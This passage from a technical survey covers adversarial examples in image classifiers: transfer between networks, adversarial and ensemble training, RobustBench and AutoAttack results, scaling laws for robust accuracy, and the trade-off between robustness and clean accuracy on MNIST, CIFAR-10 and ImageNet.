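In a linear approximation of the loss, at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can cause an error, where α = γ/(ε‖g‖). Here g is the gradient of the loss, ε is the Euclidean budget (the maximum length of a perturbation), and γ is the rise in loss needed for an error. A perturbation of length ε causes an error if the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least α. The limit follows because the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1 over perpendicular directions. Directions at equal angles to the gradient reach the limit, up to rounding and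 the number of input dimensions. If the budget is five times what an attacker would need when moving straight along the gradient, α is 1/5 and the limit is 25 directions.

With a perturbation budget of 5, the search found an average of 44 perpendicular adversarial directions for a fully connected MNIST network, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper network. Random perturbations of the same length in the space these directions spanned fooled the attacked network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%. Far fewer directions transferred between two convolutional networks: the search found 15 for one, and only about two of them fooled the other. Random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

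The number of directions partly reflects the large budget, since doubling the budget quadruples the theoretical limit. All of the directions partly align with the same gradient, so finding many of them fits the linear explanation without requiring a separate cause. The experiment adds a measure of overlap between networks.

Tramèr and colleagues also found adversarial directions that rarely transferred. They searched only the region around each image in which the attacked network is exactly linear. They found adversarial examples for 93% of test images, but only 17% of these examples transferred, compared with 95% of those made with a single step along the gradient.

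Mądry and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples lie outside a subspace near the gradient. Running PGD from different starting points, they found adversarial examples in nearly perpendicular directions, and some of the perturbations pointed away from the gradient at the original image. The subspace may describe adversarial examples close to an image, where the loss is almost linear, better than those farther away.

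### Shared non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. If two networks rely on the same pattern, reversing it should fool both. This explains why networks trained on different images from the same dataset share adversarial examples, since a pattern that holds across the dataset is present in both training sets.

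It also predicts which architectures will be easiest to fool. Ilyas's group trained five architectures on the images altered to make a ResNet-50 assign them to a fixed wrong class, using those wrong classes as labels. An architecture that learns to classify ordinary images well from this training set must be good at learning the features that the ResNet-50 uses. The group then trained the same architectures in the ordinary way and attacked them with examples made against the ResNet-50. The better an architecture had learnt from the wrongly labelled images, the more often the examples transferred to it.

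Five architectures are a small sample, and similarity to a ResNet-50 could affect both measurements for reasons unrelated to features of the data. Nakkiran provided a further test by designing adversarial examples not to transfer. New networks trained on them with the wrong labels learnt almost nothing about the true classes, which is what the feature account predicts for examples that don't transfer. His examples, like those that Crawford and colleagues classed as bugs, exploit weaknesses that other networks mostly don't share.

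Tramèr and colleagues built a dataset in which ordinary attacks fail to transfer. They altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s, allowing negative brightness, so that the two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern because neither pixel alone predicts the digit, but a quadratic model can identify the digit by multiplying the two values.

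Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, attacks on the linear model still changed the shape of the digit, while attacks on the quadratic model changed the signs of the central pixels. Neither attack fooled the other model, and fooling both required combining the two perturbations. Both models were given the same images and remained vulnerable, so for examples to transfer, models have to rely on some of the same patterns as well as being accurate and vulnerable.

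The linear and feature accounts are largely compatible, since two models can use the same patterns by having similar weights. But if both networks are far from linear, transfer should weaken under the linear account, while under the feature account it can remain strong if the networks still learn the same patterns.

### Alignment in the first steps of training

The feature account suggests that two networks' adversarial directions should line up as the networks learn about the data. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, found that they can line up sooner. He trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with different random weights and different batches of images. Before training, the angle between the two networks' adversarial directions was close to 90°, as expected for unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions. After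 a single update, the angle had fallen below 40° for one pair of fully connected networks, although both still had 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

In BenShmuel's explanation, the training updates to first-layer units point in similar directions, both within a network and between networks. If these updates are large compared with the random starting weights, they determine the adversarial direction. The effect was stronger with the Adam optimiser than with plain gradient descent. Adam's first step changes almost every weight by the full learning rate.

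The training procedure may therefore cause part of the observed transfer, independently of any features the networks have learnt. However, a network with 50% accuracy may already have learnt something, since it could give dogs slightly higher scores than cats while putting both on the same side of its boundary. BenShmuel also counted an angle of 140° as 40°, so perturbations that pointed in nearly opposite directions looked aligned, although a perturbation made for one network would not normally fool the other. The experiment shows that the directions quickly become related, but not how many adversarial examples transfer.

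### Transfer to and from adversarially trained networks

Examples made against another network can still fool an adversarially trained one, so the training does not remove all of its weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM examples made against the ordinary version and 17.9% of those made against itself. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of examples made against the adversarially trained one, compared with 89.4% of those made against itself.

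A network should normally be more vulnerable to adversarial examples made against itself than to those transferred from another network. The small reversal in Goodfellow's results was an early hint of gradient masking. The reversal was larger on ImageNet, where *Ensemble Adversarial Training* tested an Inception v3 network that had trained on its own one-step examples. The network misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples made against itself and 36.3% of those made against Inception v4, so testing it only on its own one-step examples would have overstated its robustness.

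Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far adversarial training moved the boundary on MNIST. The average gap between an ordinary network's boundary and an adversarially trained network's was 0.63 along the ordinary network's adversarial directions, compared with 0.32 between two ordinary networks. The total distance needed to cross both boundaries was about 2.3, less than half the attack's limit of 5 on perturbation size, so most perturbations were large enough to cross both.

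Training against PGD gave much better protection. Mądry and colleagues tested transfer between independently trained copies of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The table shows the percent accuracy of each row's network on examples made against each column's network.

| Network tested | Clean images | Ordinary copy's examples | FGSM-trained copy's examples | PGD-trained copy's examples |
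|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 79.7 |
| FGSM-trained | 90.3 | 56.5 | 0.0 | 71.6 |
| PGD-trained | 87.3 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 64.2 |

Examples made against an ordinarily trained copy lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.3 points, while examples made against another PGD-trained copy lowered it by 23 points. Attacking the network directly reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. An attacker without access to a robust network would therefore do much better by making examples against a robust substitute than an ordinary one. A developer who tested only with examples from ordinary networks would badly overestimate the network's robustness.

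Transfer was strongest between networks trained in the same way, which fits the idea that they share features. PGD examples that fooled one FGSM-trained network fooled its copy every time. This is surprising because FGSM-trained networks fail by learning to make one-step attacks ineffective, and each might do this in its own way.

All the networks in the table share one architecture, so it is less informative about transfer between different designs. Mądry and colleagues chose similar networks because they considered them the likely worst case for a defender. The shared architecture may also explain why results disagree about attacks with many steps. Between ordinary wide copies, PGD transferred better than FGSM, which left 21.3% accuracy. On ImageNet, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that attacks with many steps transferred less well than FGSM between different architectures. Extra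 steps may adapt the perturbation to details that a copy shares but a different design does not.

A strong direct attack can also transfer poorly. Mądry's group tried replacing the usual loss in PGD with one based on differences between class scores. Used directly against the PGD-trained network, 30 steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 46.8%, close to the 45.8% from 20 steps of ordinary PGD. But when the examples were made against a robust copy, the original network's accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 64.2% for seven steps of ordinary PGD.

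They also concluded that larger networks reduce transfer. This is harder to judge because larger networks were also more accurate on clean images. Examples transferred between PGD-trained copies of a narrower ResNet lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 57.7%, a fall of 21.7 points, slightly less than the 23.1 points for the wide network.

### Training on examples from other networks

A network trained on its own one-step adversarial examples can lower its loss by making those examples weaker. Ensemble adversarial training addresses this by adding examples made against other, previously trained networks, which often transfer to the network being trained. Because the other networks' weights are fixed, training cannot weaken these examples.

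In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, half the images in each ImageNet batch were one-step adversarial examples. They were made against either the network in training or one of two or three fixed networks, chosen at random for each batch. Examples made against the fixed networks need to be computed only once, so each batch can take less computation than in standard one-step training. However, training took longer to converge. Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the earlier one-step method.

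The researchers tested whether the protection extended to new sources by making examples against three networks they had kept out of training. They used five attacks on each network and five on all three together, for a total of 20. The table shows error rates in percent with a budget of 16/256. Its last column gives the error under the most successful of the 20 attacks.

| Network and training | Clean images | Own one-step examples | Worst transferred attack |
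|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, own examples | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, with two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, with three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, own examples | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, with two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

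For both architectures, adding examples from two fixed networks cut the highest error on transferred attacks by about seven points compared with training only on the network's own examples. Adding a third fixed network hardly helped Inception v3 against transferred attacks. It also reduced the share of the network's own examples in training, which made the network much more vulnerable to such examples. The researchers concluded that the benefit comes mainly from examples the network cannot weaken, and less from the variety of sources.

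The networks held out of training were close relatives of those used in it. For example, a 101-layer ResNet was held out, while a 50-layer ResNet was one of the fixed networks used in training. The results are therefore weaker evidence about attacks from very different models. The method's theoretical guarantee also covers new transfer attacks only if they are not much stronger, on average, than the ones in training.

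*PubDef* (2023) applies a similar idea to attacks that use publicly available models. If examples from these models cluster together or vary in only a few directions, training on a few of them may protect against the rest. To check this, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most, to 264 adversarial versions of a test image. For three CIFAR-10 images, they saw some evidence that examples made against robustly trained models varied in only a few directions, but three images are too few to establish a general pattern.

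Networks trained to resist transferred examples remain vulnerable to an attacker who can use their gradients. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found that taking a small random step before the one-step attack raised the error of the Inception v3 network trained on its own adversarial examples from 26.6% to 64.8%. The ensemble-trained networks did about as badly against this attack, and attacks with many steps also defeated them. Mądry and colleagues note that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks when applied to them directly.

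A 2017 competition on adversarial examples tested ensemble adversarial training against outside attackers. An Inception ResNet v2 trained this way came first among 70 defences in the opening round, averaging 95.3% accuracy on attacked images and 97.9% on clean ones. Its developers then released it, so other teams could attack it directly. In the final round, the winning defence, which removed noise from the images, also averaged 95.3%, but one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered each image before passing it to the released network.

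## How much robustness adversarial training gives

Ordinary networks get almost no CIFAR-10 images right under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255. With adversarial training, the best verified result in April 2026 was 73.71% accuracy at the same budget, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. That network got about 6% of the test images wrong even without an attack.

### What a robustness figure means

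Robust accuracy depends on the test images, the norm and budget that limit the change to each image, the attack, and what the attacker knows about the model. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 85.6% on FGSM examples made against a normally trained copy, 56.1% on FGSM examples made against the network itself, and 45.8% on examples made against it with 20 steps of PGD.

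Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no allowed change causes an error. Nobody can try every allowed change, so an attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out. A more thorough search can lower that limit. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, Mądry's network was 93.2% accurate against 40 PGD steps, but 89.3% accurate against 100 steps from each of 20 random starts.

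A mathematical proof can give a lower limit on robust accuracy. The RobustBench leaderboard includes a small network with 32.64% accuracy under attack and a proof of robustness for 32.24% of images, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For the most accurate networks on the leaderboard, only the upper limit, from attacks, is known.

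### From FGSM tests to AutoAttack

Early papers often tested defences with FGSM alone. Mądry and colleagues mention one paper that reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7. An attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, so true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes could not exceed 10%. At least 60 of the 70 percentage points came from the weakness of FGSM.

PGD is stronger, but its results depend on the step size, the number of steps and the loss. GAIRAT, for example, looked robust to PGD until attackers rescaled its scores. Researchers usually chose the attack settings for their own defences, which also made results hard to compare.

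Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of these choices. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which alters random squares of pixels without using gradients. An image counts towards a network's accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Four published defences on RobustBench have less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

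A fixed set of attacks can also miss errors, particularly when a defence includes operations that make gradients uninformative. RobustBench therefore records the lowest accuracy any other attack has achieved. One defence, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% after more random restarts. Another network with the same defence had 0.16% accuracy under an attack designed for that defence.

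The same problem affects entries near the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse adds an operation to a finished network that removes small variations in its internal features. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the 73.71% network to 75.28%. The attackers then replaced the added operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. Another defence, built on a network with 66.56% robust accuracy, seemed to raise it to 71.28%, but adversarial examples made against the original network lowered it to 64.20%.

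### What produced the gains

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported the 73.71% result. The table shows how CIFAR-10 results rose to that level, with the lowest accuracy RobustBench records for each network. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the two numbers after it are the network's depth and its width relative to a standard design. "Generated" images come from a generative model, which produces new images resembling those it was trained on.

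| Year | Network | Main feature | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WRN-34-10 | Mądry's PGD training | 44.04 |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | Larger network, no added images | 57.14 |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated images | 64.20 |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated images | 66.10 |
| 2022 | WRN-34-10 | Better training, no added images | 58.04 |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million images from better generators | 70.69 |
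| 2023 | Modified WRN-70-16 | Changes to the architecture | 71.07 |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated images | 73.71 |

Better training methods raised the accuracy of WRN-34-10 by 14 points without any added images. WRN-70-16 improved by a similar amount with generated images, from 57.14% to 70.69%. Image quality seems to matter more than quantity. A smaller network, WRN-28-10, reached 63.38% with 100 million images from an older generator and 67.31% with 20 million from a better one. These comparisons are approximate because each paper also changed other training settings.

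On ImageNet, researchers usually test with a budget of 4/255, so the results are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10. The leading networks on RobustBench's ImageNet list had just under 60% robust accuracy in 2024. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes in architecture and training had a large effect. The most important change was to process the image with a few convolutional layers first, instead of cutting it directly into square patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) cites the gains from 50 million added images on CIFAR-10, and from larger networks on ImageNet, as reasons to scale up adversarial training further.

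The effects of architecture and training on robustness are hard to separate on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four robust networks with the same budget. Three had trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation (random alterations of the training images), while the fourth, a ResNet-101, had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser. A difference in robustness between the ResNet and the others could therefore come from its architecture or its training.

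### Why robustness needs more data

A classifier can need far more training examples to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary inputs. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, each with a mean of +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and a standard deviation of 5. A single coordinate is weak evidence of the class, but the sign of their sum almost always matches it.

A learner that sees one positive example can use its coordinates as the weights of a linear classifier. The weights are mostly noise, but this noise is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so the errors largely cancel. The classifier gets more than 99.9% of ordinary inputs right, with an average score of about 10,000 on the correct side.

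An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can exploit every weight, including the noisy ones. The attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 20,300, so robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten examples instead removes much of the noise from the weights. The attack then lowers the score by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

The gap grows with the number of coordinates. With a million coordinates, and enough extra noise that one example still gives the same ordinary accuracy, the learner needs about ten times as many examples for robustness as before. In 2018, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that for data of this kind, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates, whatever the learning method. Real images don't form two simple clouds, so the proof is a reason to expect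 that robustness takes more data, but it doesn't give an estimate of how much.

An image generator can easily supply more training data because it can produce an almost unlimited number of variations on the photographs it was trained on. The network then doesn't have to train repeatedly on the same images, a repetition that could contribute to robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training. One network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained entirely on generated images reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than any earlier network, even though most earlier record holders had also trained on the original photographs.

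### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether larger networks and more data could solve the problem. In 238 training runs, they varied the network from 6 million to 316 million parameters and the training set from 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. An FID of 0 means no measurable difference, and their generators had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

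They fitted the loss on test images with the formula

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Both B′ and E′ depend on image quality: E′, for instance, is E(1 + FID)^p, where the fit determines E and p. The estimated minimum loss was 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect ones.

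The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size (N) and dataset size (D). One adversarial training step with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, and a full run takes roughly 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. With good images, N and D should increase at nearly the same rate. For 100 times the computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times as large.

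Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. They used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Another of their networks reached 73.71% after training on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct, which took more than 10²¹ operations.

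Further scaling looks much less promising. According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect images. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the record network.

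### How far to trust the extrapolation

The formula is well supported within the range of the experiments. It predicted the losses for two image generators not used in the fit, and following it led to better networks. However, the estimate of 10³⁰ operations is eight or nine orders of magnitude more than the largest run used.

The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues regard their different fits as broadly consistent, but one of them, a simpler power law, has no minimum loss. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the main formula's minimum of 0.56.

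The 90% figure also depends on extending the results to perfect images, which no generator produces, and on converting the predicted loss into accuracy. All the networks were wide residual networks trained with the same method. Better methods have already added 14 points to one architecture, and the formula can't predict the effect of new ones. The formula is useful for deciding how to use computation with current methods, but the plateau and the 10³⁰ operations are rough estimates of what those methods could achieve.

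### When people misread the attacked images

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to classify them and rated their confidence as low or high.

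The three people classified about 64% of these images correctly on average. Assuming they would classify all the remaining test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 classified 44.12% of these images correctly, for an overall accuracy of 85.31% under the same assumption.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the full test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network. In one example, an attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to participants. When the researchers excluded the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

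The study is too small to give a precise human limit, and its participants knew the purpose of the research. They also misclassified at least one in ten of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause every mistake. On the other hand, the attack targeted the network rather than people, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them. The agreement with the scaling formula could therefore be a coincidence.

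Bartoldson and colleagues show that an attack within the 8/255 budget can change a CIFAR-10 image so much that its original label no longer fits. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training can also produce such invalid images. They recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that keep the original object recognisable.

### Changes outside the training budget

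Adversarial training with changes of one size gives little protection against larger ones. Mądry's MNIST network, trained with a budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when attacks slightly exceeded that budget. On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues' PGD-trained network lost about three-quarters of its robust accuracy when the attack budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255.

A different norm allows different changes, even when the total change is small. A Euclidean limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by half the brightness range. Training with a max-norm limit of 8/255 never includes such a change, which is 16 times too large. Mądry and colleagues did find that their MNIST network resisted PGD changes with Euclidean lengths of up to 4.5, which are large enough to confuse people. But the network sets dark pixels to zero, which also sets their gradients to zero, so PGD may have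 missed some of the network's errors.

On ImageNet, the results for other norms are more encouraging. Singh and colleagues trained only against max-norm attacks, but their changes to architecture and training improved robustness even more against attacks limited by the Euclidean norm or by the sum of the absolute changes.

Many realistic changes have no size limit. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models on colour shifts, geometric overlays, inserted objects, image corruptions and artistic versions of objects. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after a change. Most of the models had no adversarial training, and the changes did not use the models' gradients, so the results are not comparable with AutoAttack figures.

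Across the models, ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for ten times as many parameters. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Models trained on 22 billion images were only about as robust. The models also differed in architecture and training method, so these figures don't isolate the effect of data.

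Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on images with geometric overlays. The networks learnt to cope with overlays of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not with new colours. The overlays did not depend on the network's errors, so this was closer to ordinary data augmentation than to adversarial training. Even so, the result shows that a network can learn to ignore one property of a disturbance and remain sensitive to another.

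### Why the errors persist

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* offers a geometric explanation for the remaining errors. For each class, it studies the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. The researchers sample this set by starting with random noise and changing the pixels until the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate how many directions the samples vary in. One of their measures, the participation ratio, equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others.

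CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values. For an ordinary network, the samples for one class varied in about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for real images of that class. A set with so many dimensions fills much of the image space, so almost any image is close to it. An attacker can therefore make a small change to an image of a dog and move it into the region that the network classifies as "cat".

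This account predicts that robust networks accept lower-dimensional sets of images, and the researchers found this pattern across 18 networks. The sets averaged about 250 dimensions for the most robust networks. Some samples from these networks' lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs or deer, while nearly all the others looked like noise. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions per class, and none of its samples were recognisable.

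The correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes the errors. The method may produce part of the correlation, because a network that is easy to fool needs only small changes to the starting noise, so the samples keep most of the noise's dimensions. Robust networks are also less confident, typically giving the correct class a probability of 60% to 70% on ordinary images. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects a more extreme set of images for them than for ordinary networks. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training networks to accept lower-dimensional sets and measuring whether robust accuracy rises. None of the 18 networks was trained with that aim.

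## What adversarial training does to accuracy on ordinary inputs

In Goodfellow's experiments, adversarial training slightly lowered the error on clean MNIST digits, but it usually raises the error on clean photographs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured the effect at several perturbation budgets in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). For each budget, they trained one network on PGD examples alone and another on an equal mixture of clean images and PGD examples. The table compares each network's accuracy on clean images with an ordinary network's, and gives its accuracy under attacks with the same budget used in training. Accuracies are percentages, and budgets are in the max norm.

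| Dataset and budget | Clean, ordinary | Clean, mixture | Clean, PGD only | Robust, mixture | Robust, PGD only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31 | 99.43 | 99.36 | 95.29 | 95.05 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31 | 99.22 | 98.99 | 90.79 | 92.86 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31 | 99.17 | 97.37 | 89.51 | 89.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20 | 90.13 | 89.64 | 69.10 | 69.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20 | 88.27 | 86.54 | 55.60 | 57.79 |
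| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20 | 84.72 | 79.57 | 37.56 | 41.93 |

On MNIST, clean accuracy rose only at the smallest perturbation budget, and by at most 12 images in 10,000. On CIFAR-10, it fell at every budget. Keeping clean images in the training set recovered about five points of clean accuracy at 8/255 but lowered robust accuracy by more than four points.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the size of the training set. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss. They compare adversarial training to data augmentation, which helps most when a network has too little data and a good classifier should ignore the changes made to the images anyway.

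### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy with a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In one version, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one reliable feature that equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Each input also has 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with a mean of 0.02y and a variance of 1. The sign of one weak feature gives the right class only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 also has a mean of 0.02y, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

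An attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.04 against the true class. The average of these features then has a mean of −0.02y, and its sign matches the true class only 2.3% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses this feature alone has 90% accuracy with or without the attack. This robust classifier is 7.7 points less accurate on clean inputs than one that averages the weak features, which are non-robust in Ilyas's sense.

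Combining both kinds of feature in the best possible way gives 98.8% clean accuracy but only 6.7% under this attack. No classifier with that clean accuracy can do much better. When the attack changes a positive example whose reliable feature is right, it gives the weak features the distribution of the negative class. The example then looks exactly like an ordinary negative example whose reliable feature is wrong, so any answer is wrong for one of the two. The reliable feature is right in 90% of attacked examples and wrong in 10% of ordinary ones, so robust accuracy can be at most nine times the clean error. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy has at most 45% robust accuracy, and one with 98% has at most 18%. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier designed with exact knowledge of the distribution.

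In this problem, adversarial training leads a linear classifier to use only the reliable feature. For each unit of weight, a weak feature adds 0.02 to the score margin on average and the attack subtracts 0.04, so shrinking the weight to zero lowers the loss. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar threshold in linear classifiers that told MNIST 5s from 7s, where the adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the digit. They also trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

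### Whether real images force the trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that common image datasets don't have this problem, because their classes are far apart. They measured the smallest max-norm distance between training images of different classes. In their comparison, it was 0.737 on MNIST, where the usual perturbation budget was 0.1, and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, where the budget was 0.031. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094 after they removed a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image.

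If every possible member of one class is at least 2r from every possible member of another, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also withstand any change smaller than r. It only has to assign each input to the class with the nearest possible member, because an image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others. With a separation of 0.212, the classifier could withstand any change smaller than 0.106, or about 27/255. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the classes in Tsipras's problem overlap, and that its limit applies only when the budget is at least twice the weak features' mean.

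But this classifier needs access to every possible image in each class. A new photograph may be far from all the training images, including those of its own class, and then its distances to them aren't enough to determine what it shows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a dataset do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution it came from.

Tsipras's problem would also pass the separation test. In a sample of 60,000 examples from the version above, the closest two examples of opposite classes would typically be more than 4 apart in the max norm, about a hundred times the attack's budget of 0.04, because at least one of the 10,000 noisy coordinates nearly always differs a lot. Yet no classifier for this problem is both very accurate and robust, so well-separated samples don't rule out a trade-off.

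*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a different objection, about the labels. It argues that the attack in Tsipras's problem does not produce proper adversarial examples, although it allows that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. For example, a positive example with a correct reliable feature might have weak features that average −0.02 after the attack, but 99.7% of the ordinary inputs that look like this are negative. If the correct label is the more likely class given all the features, the attack has changed the correct label, and a classifier is right to change its answer.

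For photographs, however, the correct label is usually what a person sees. If people don't notice a change to the weak features, the label stays the same and the trade-off remains. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks may outperform people on some benchmarks because the networks use brittle patterns that people are insensitive to.

### How limited data can cause the loss

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs. They add that large networks are flexible enough to represent such a classifier, so they look to the limited amount of training data to explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

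Extra training examples can do harm even when their labels are correct. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₃, and a learner picks the smallest weights, in the Euclidean norm, that fit its data. From the single example (0, 0, 1), whose output is 1, it learns the weights (0, 0, 1). The only error is the zero weight on x₁, which should be 1. Now add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The weight on x₁ is now halfway to its correct value, but x₂ has a weight of 0.5 when it should have none.

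Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the two inputs vary. If they are uncorrelated, and x₁² averages 1 and x₂² averages 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10, or 2.75. Adding the example (1, 0, 0) would remove the error. According to this explanation, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the network fits the perturbed examples in a way that makes its predictions on other inputs worse, and enough data would correct this.

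On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images. This seems to conflict with Tsipras's experiments, in which adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary inputs when data was scarce but reduced it when there was more. Theoretical work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan's group cites, may reconcile the two results. In that work, the gap first grows and then shrinks to zero as examples are added if the perturbations are small, but it persists however much data there is if they are large enough to change the true answer. Both cases may occur within CIFAR-10, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within 8/255 can make some of its images unrecognisable.

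Unlabelled images can reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. In robust self-training, an ordinary network trained on the labelled images first assigns labels to the unlabelled ones. A second network then trains on clean and adversarial versions of both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, this method gives the best possible robustness without raising the clean error. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the attack used 20 PGD steps.

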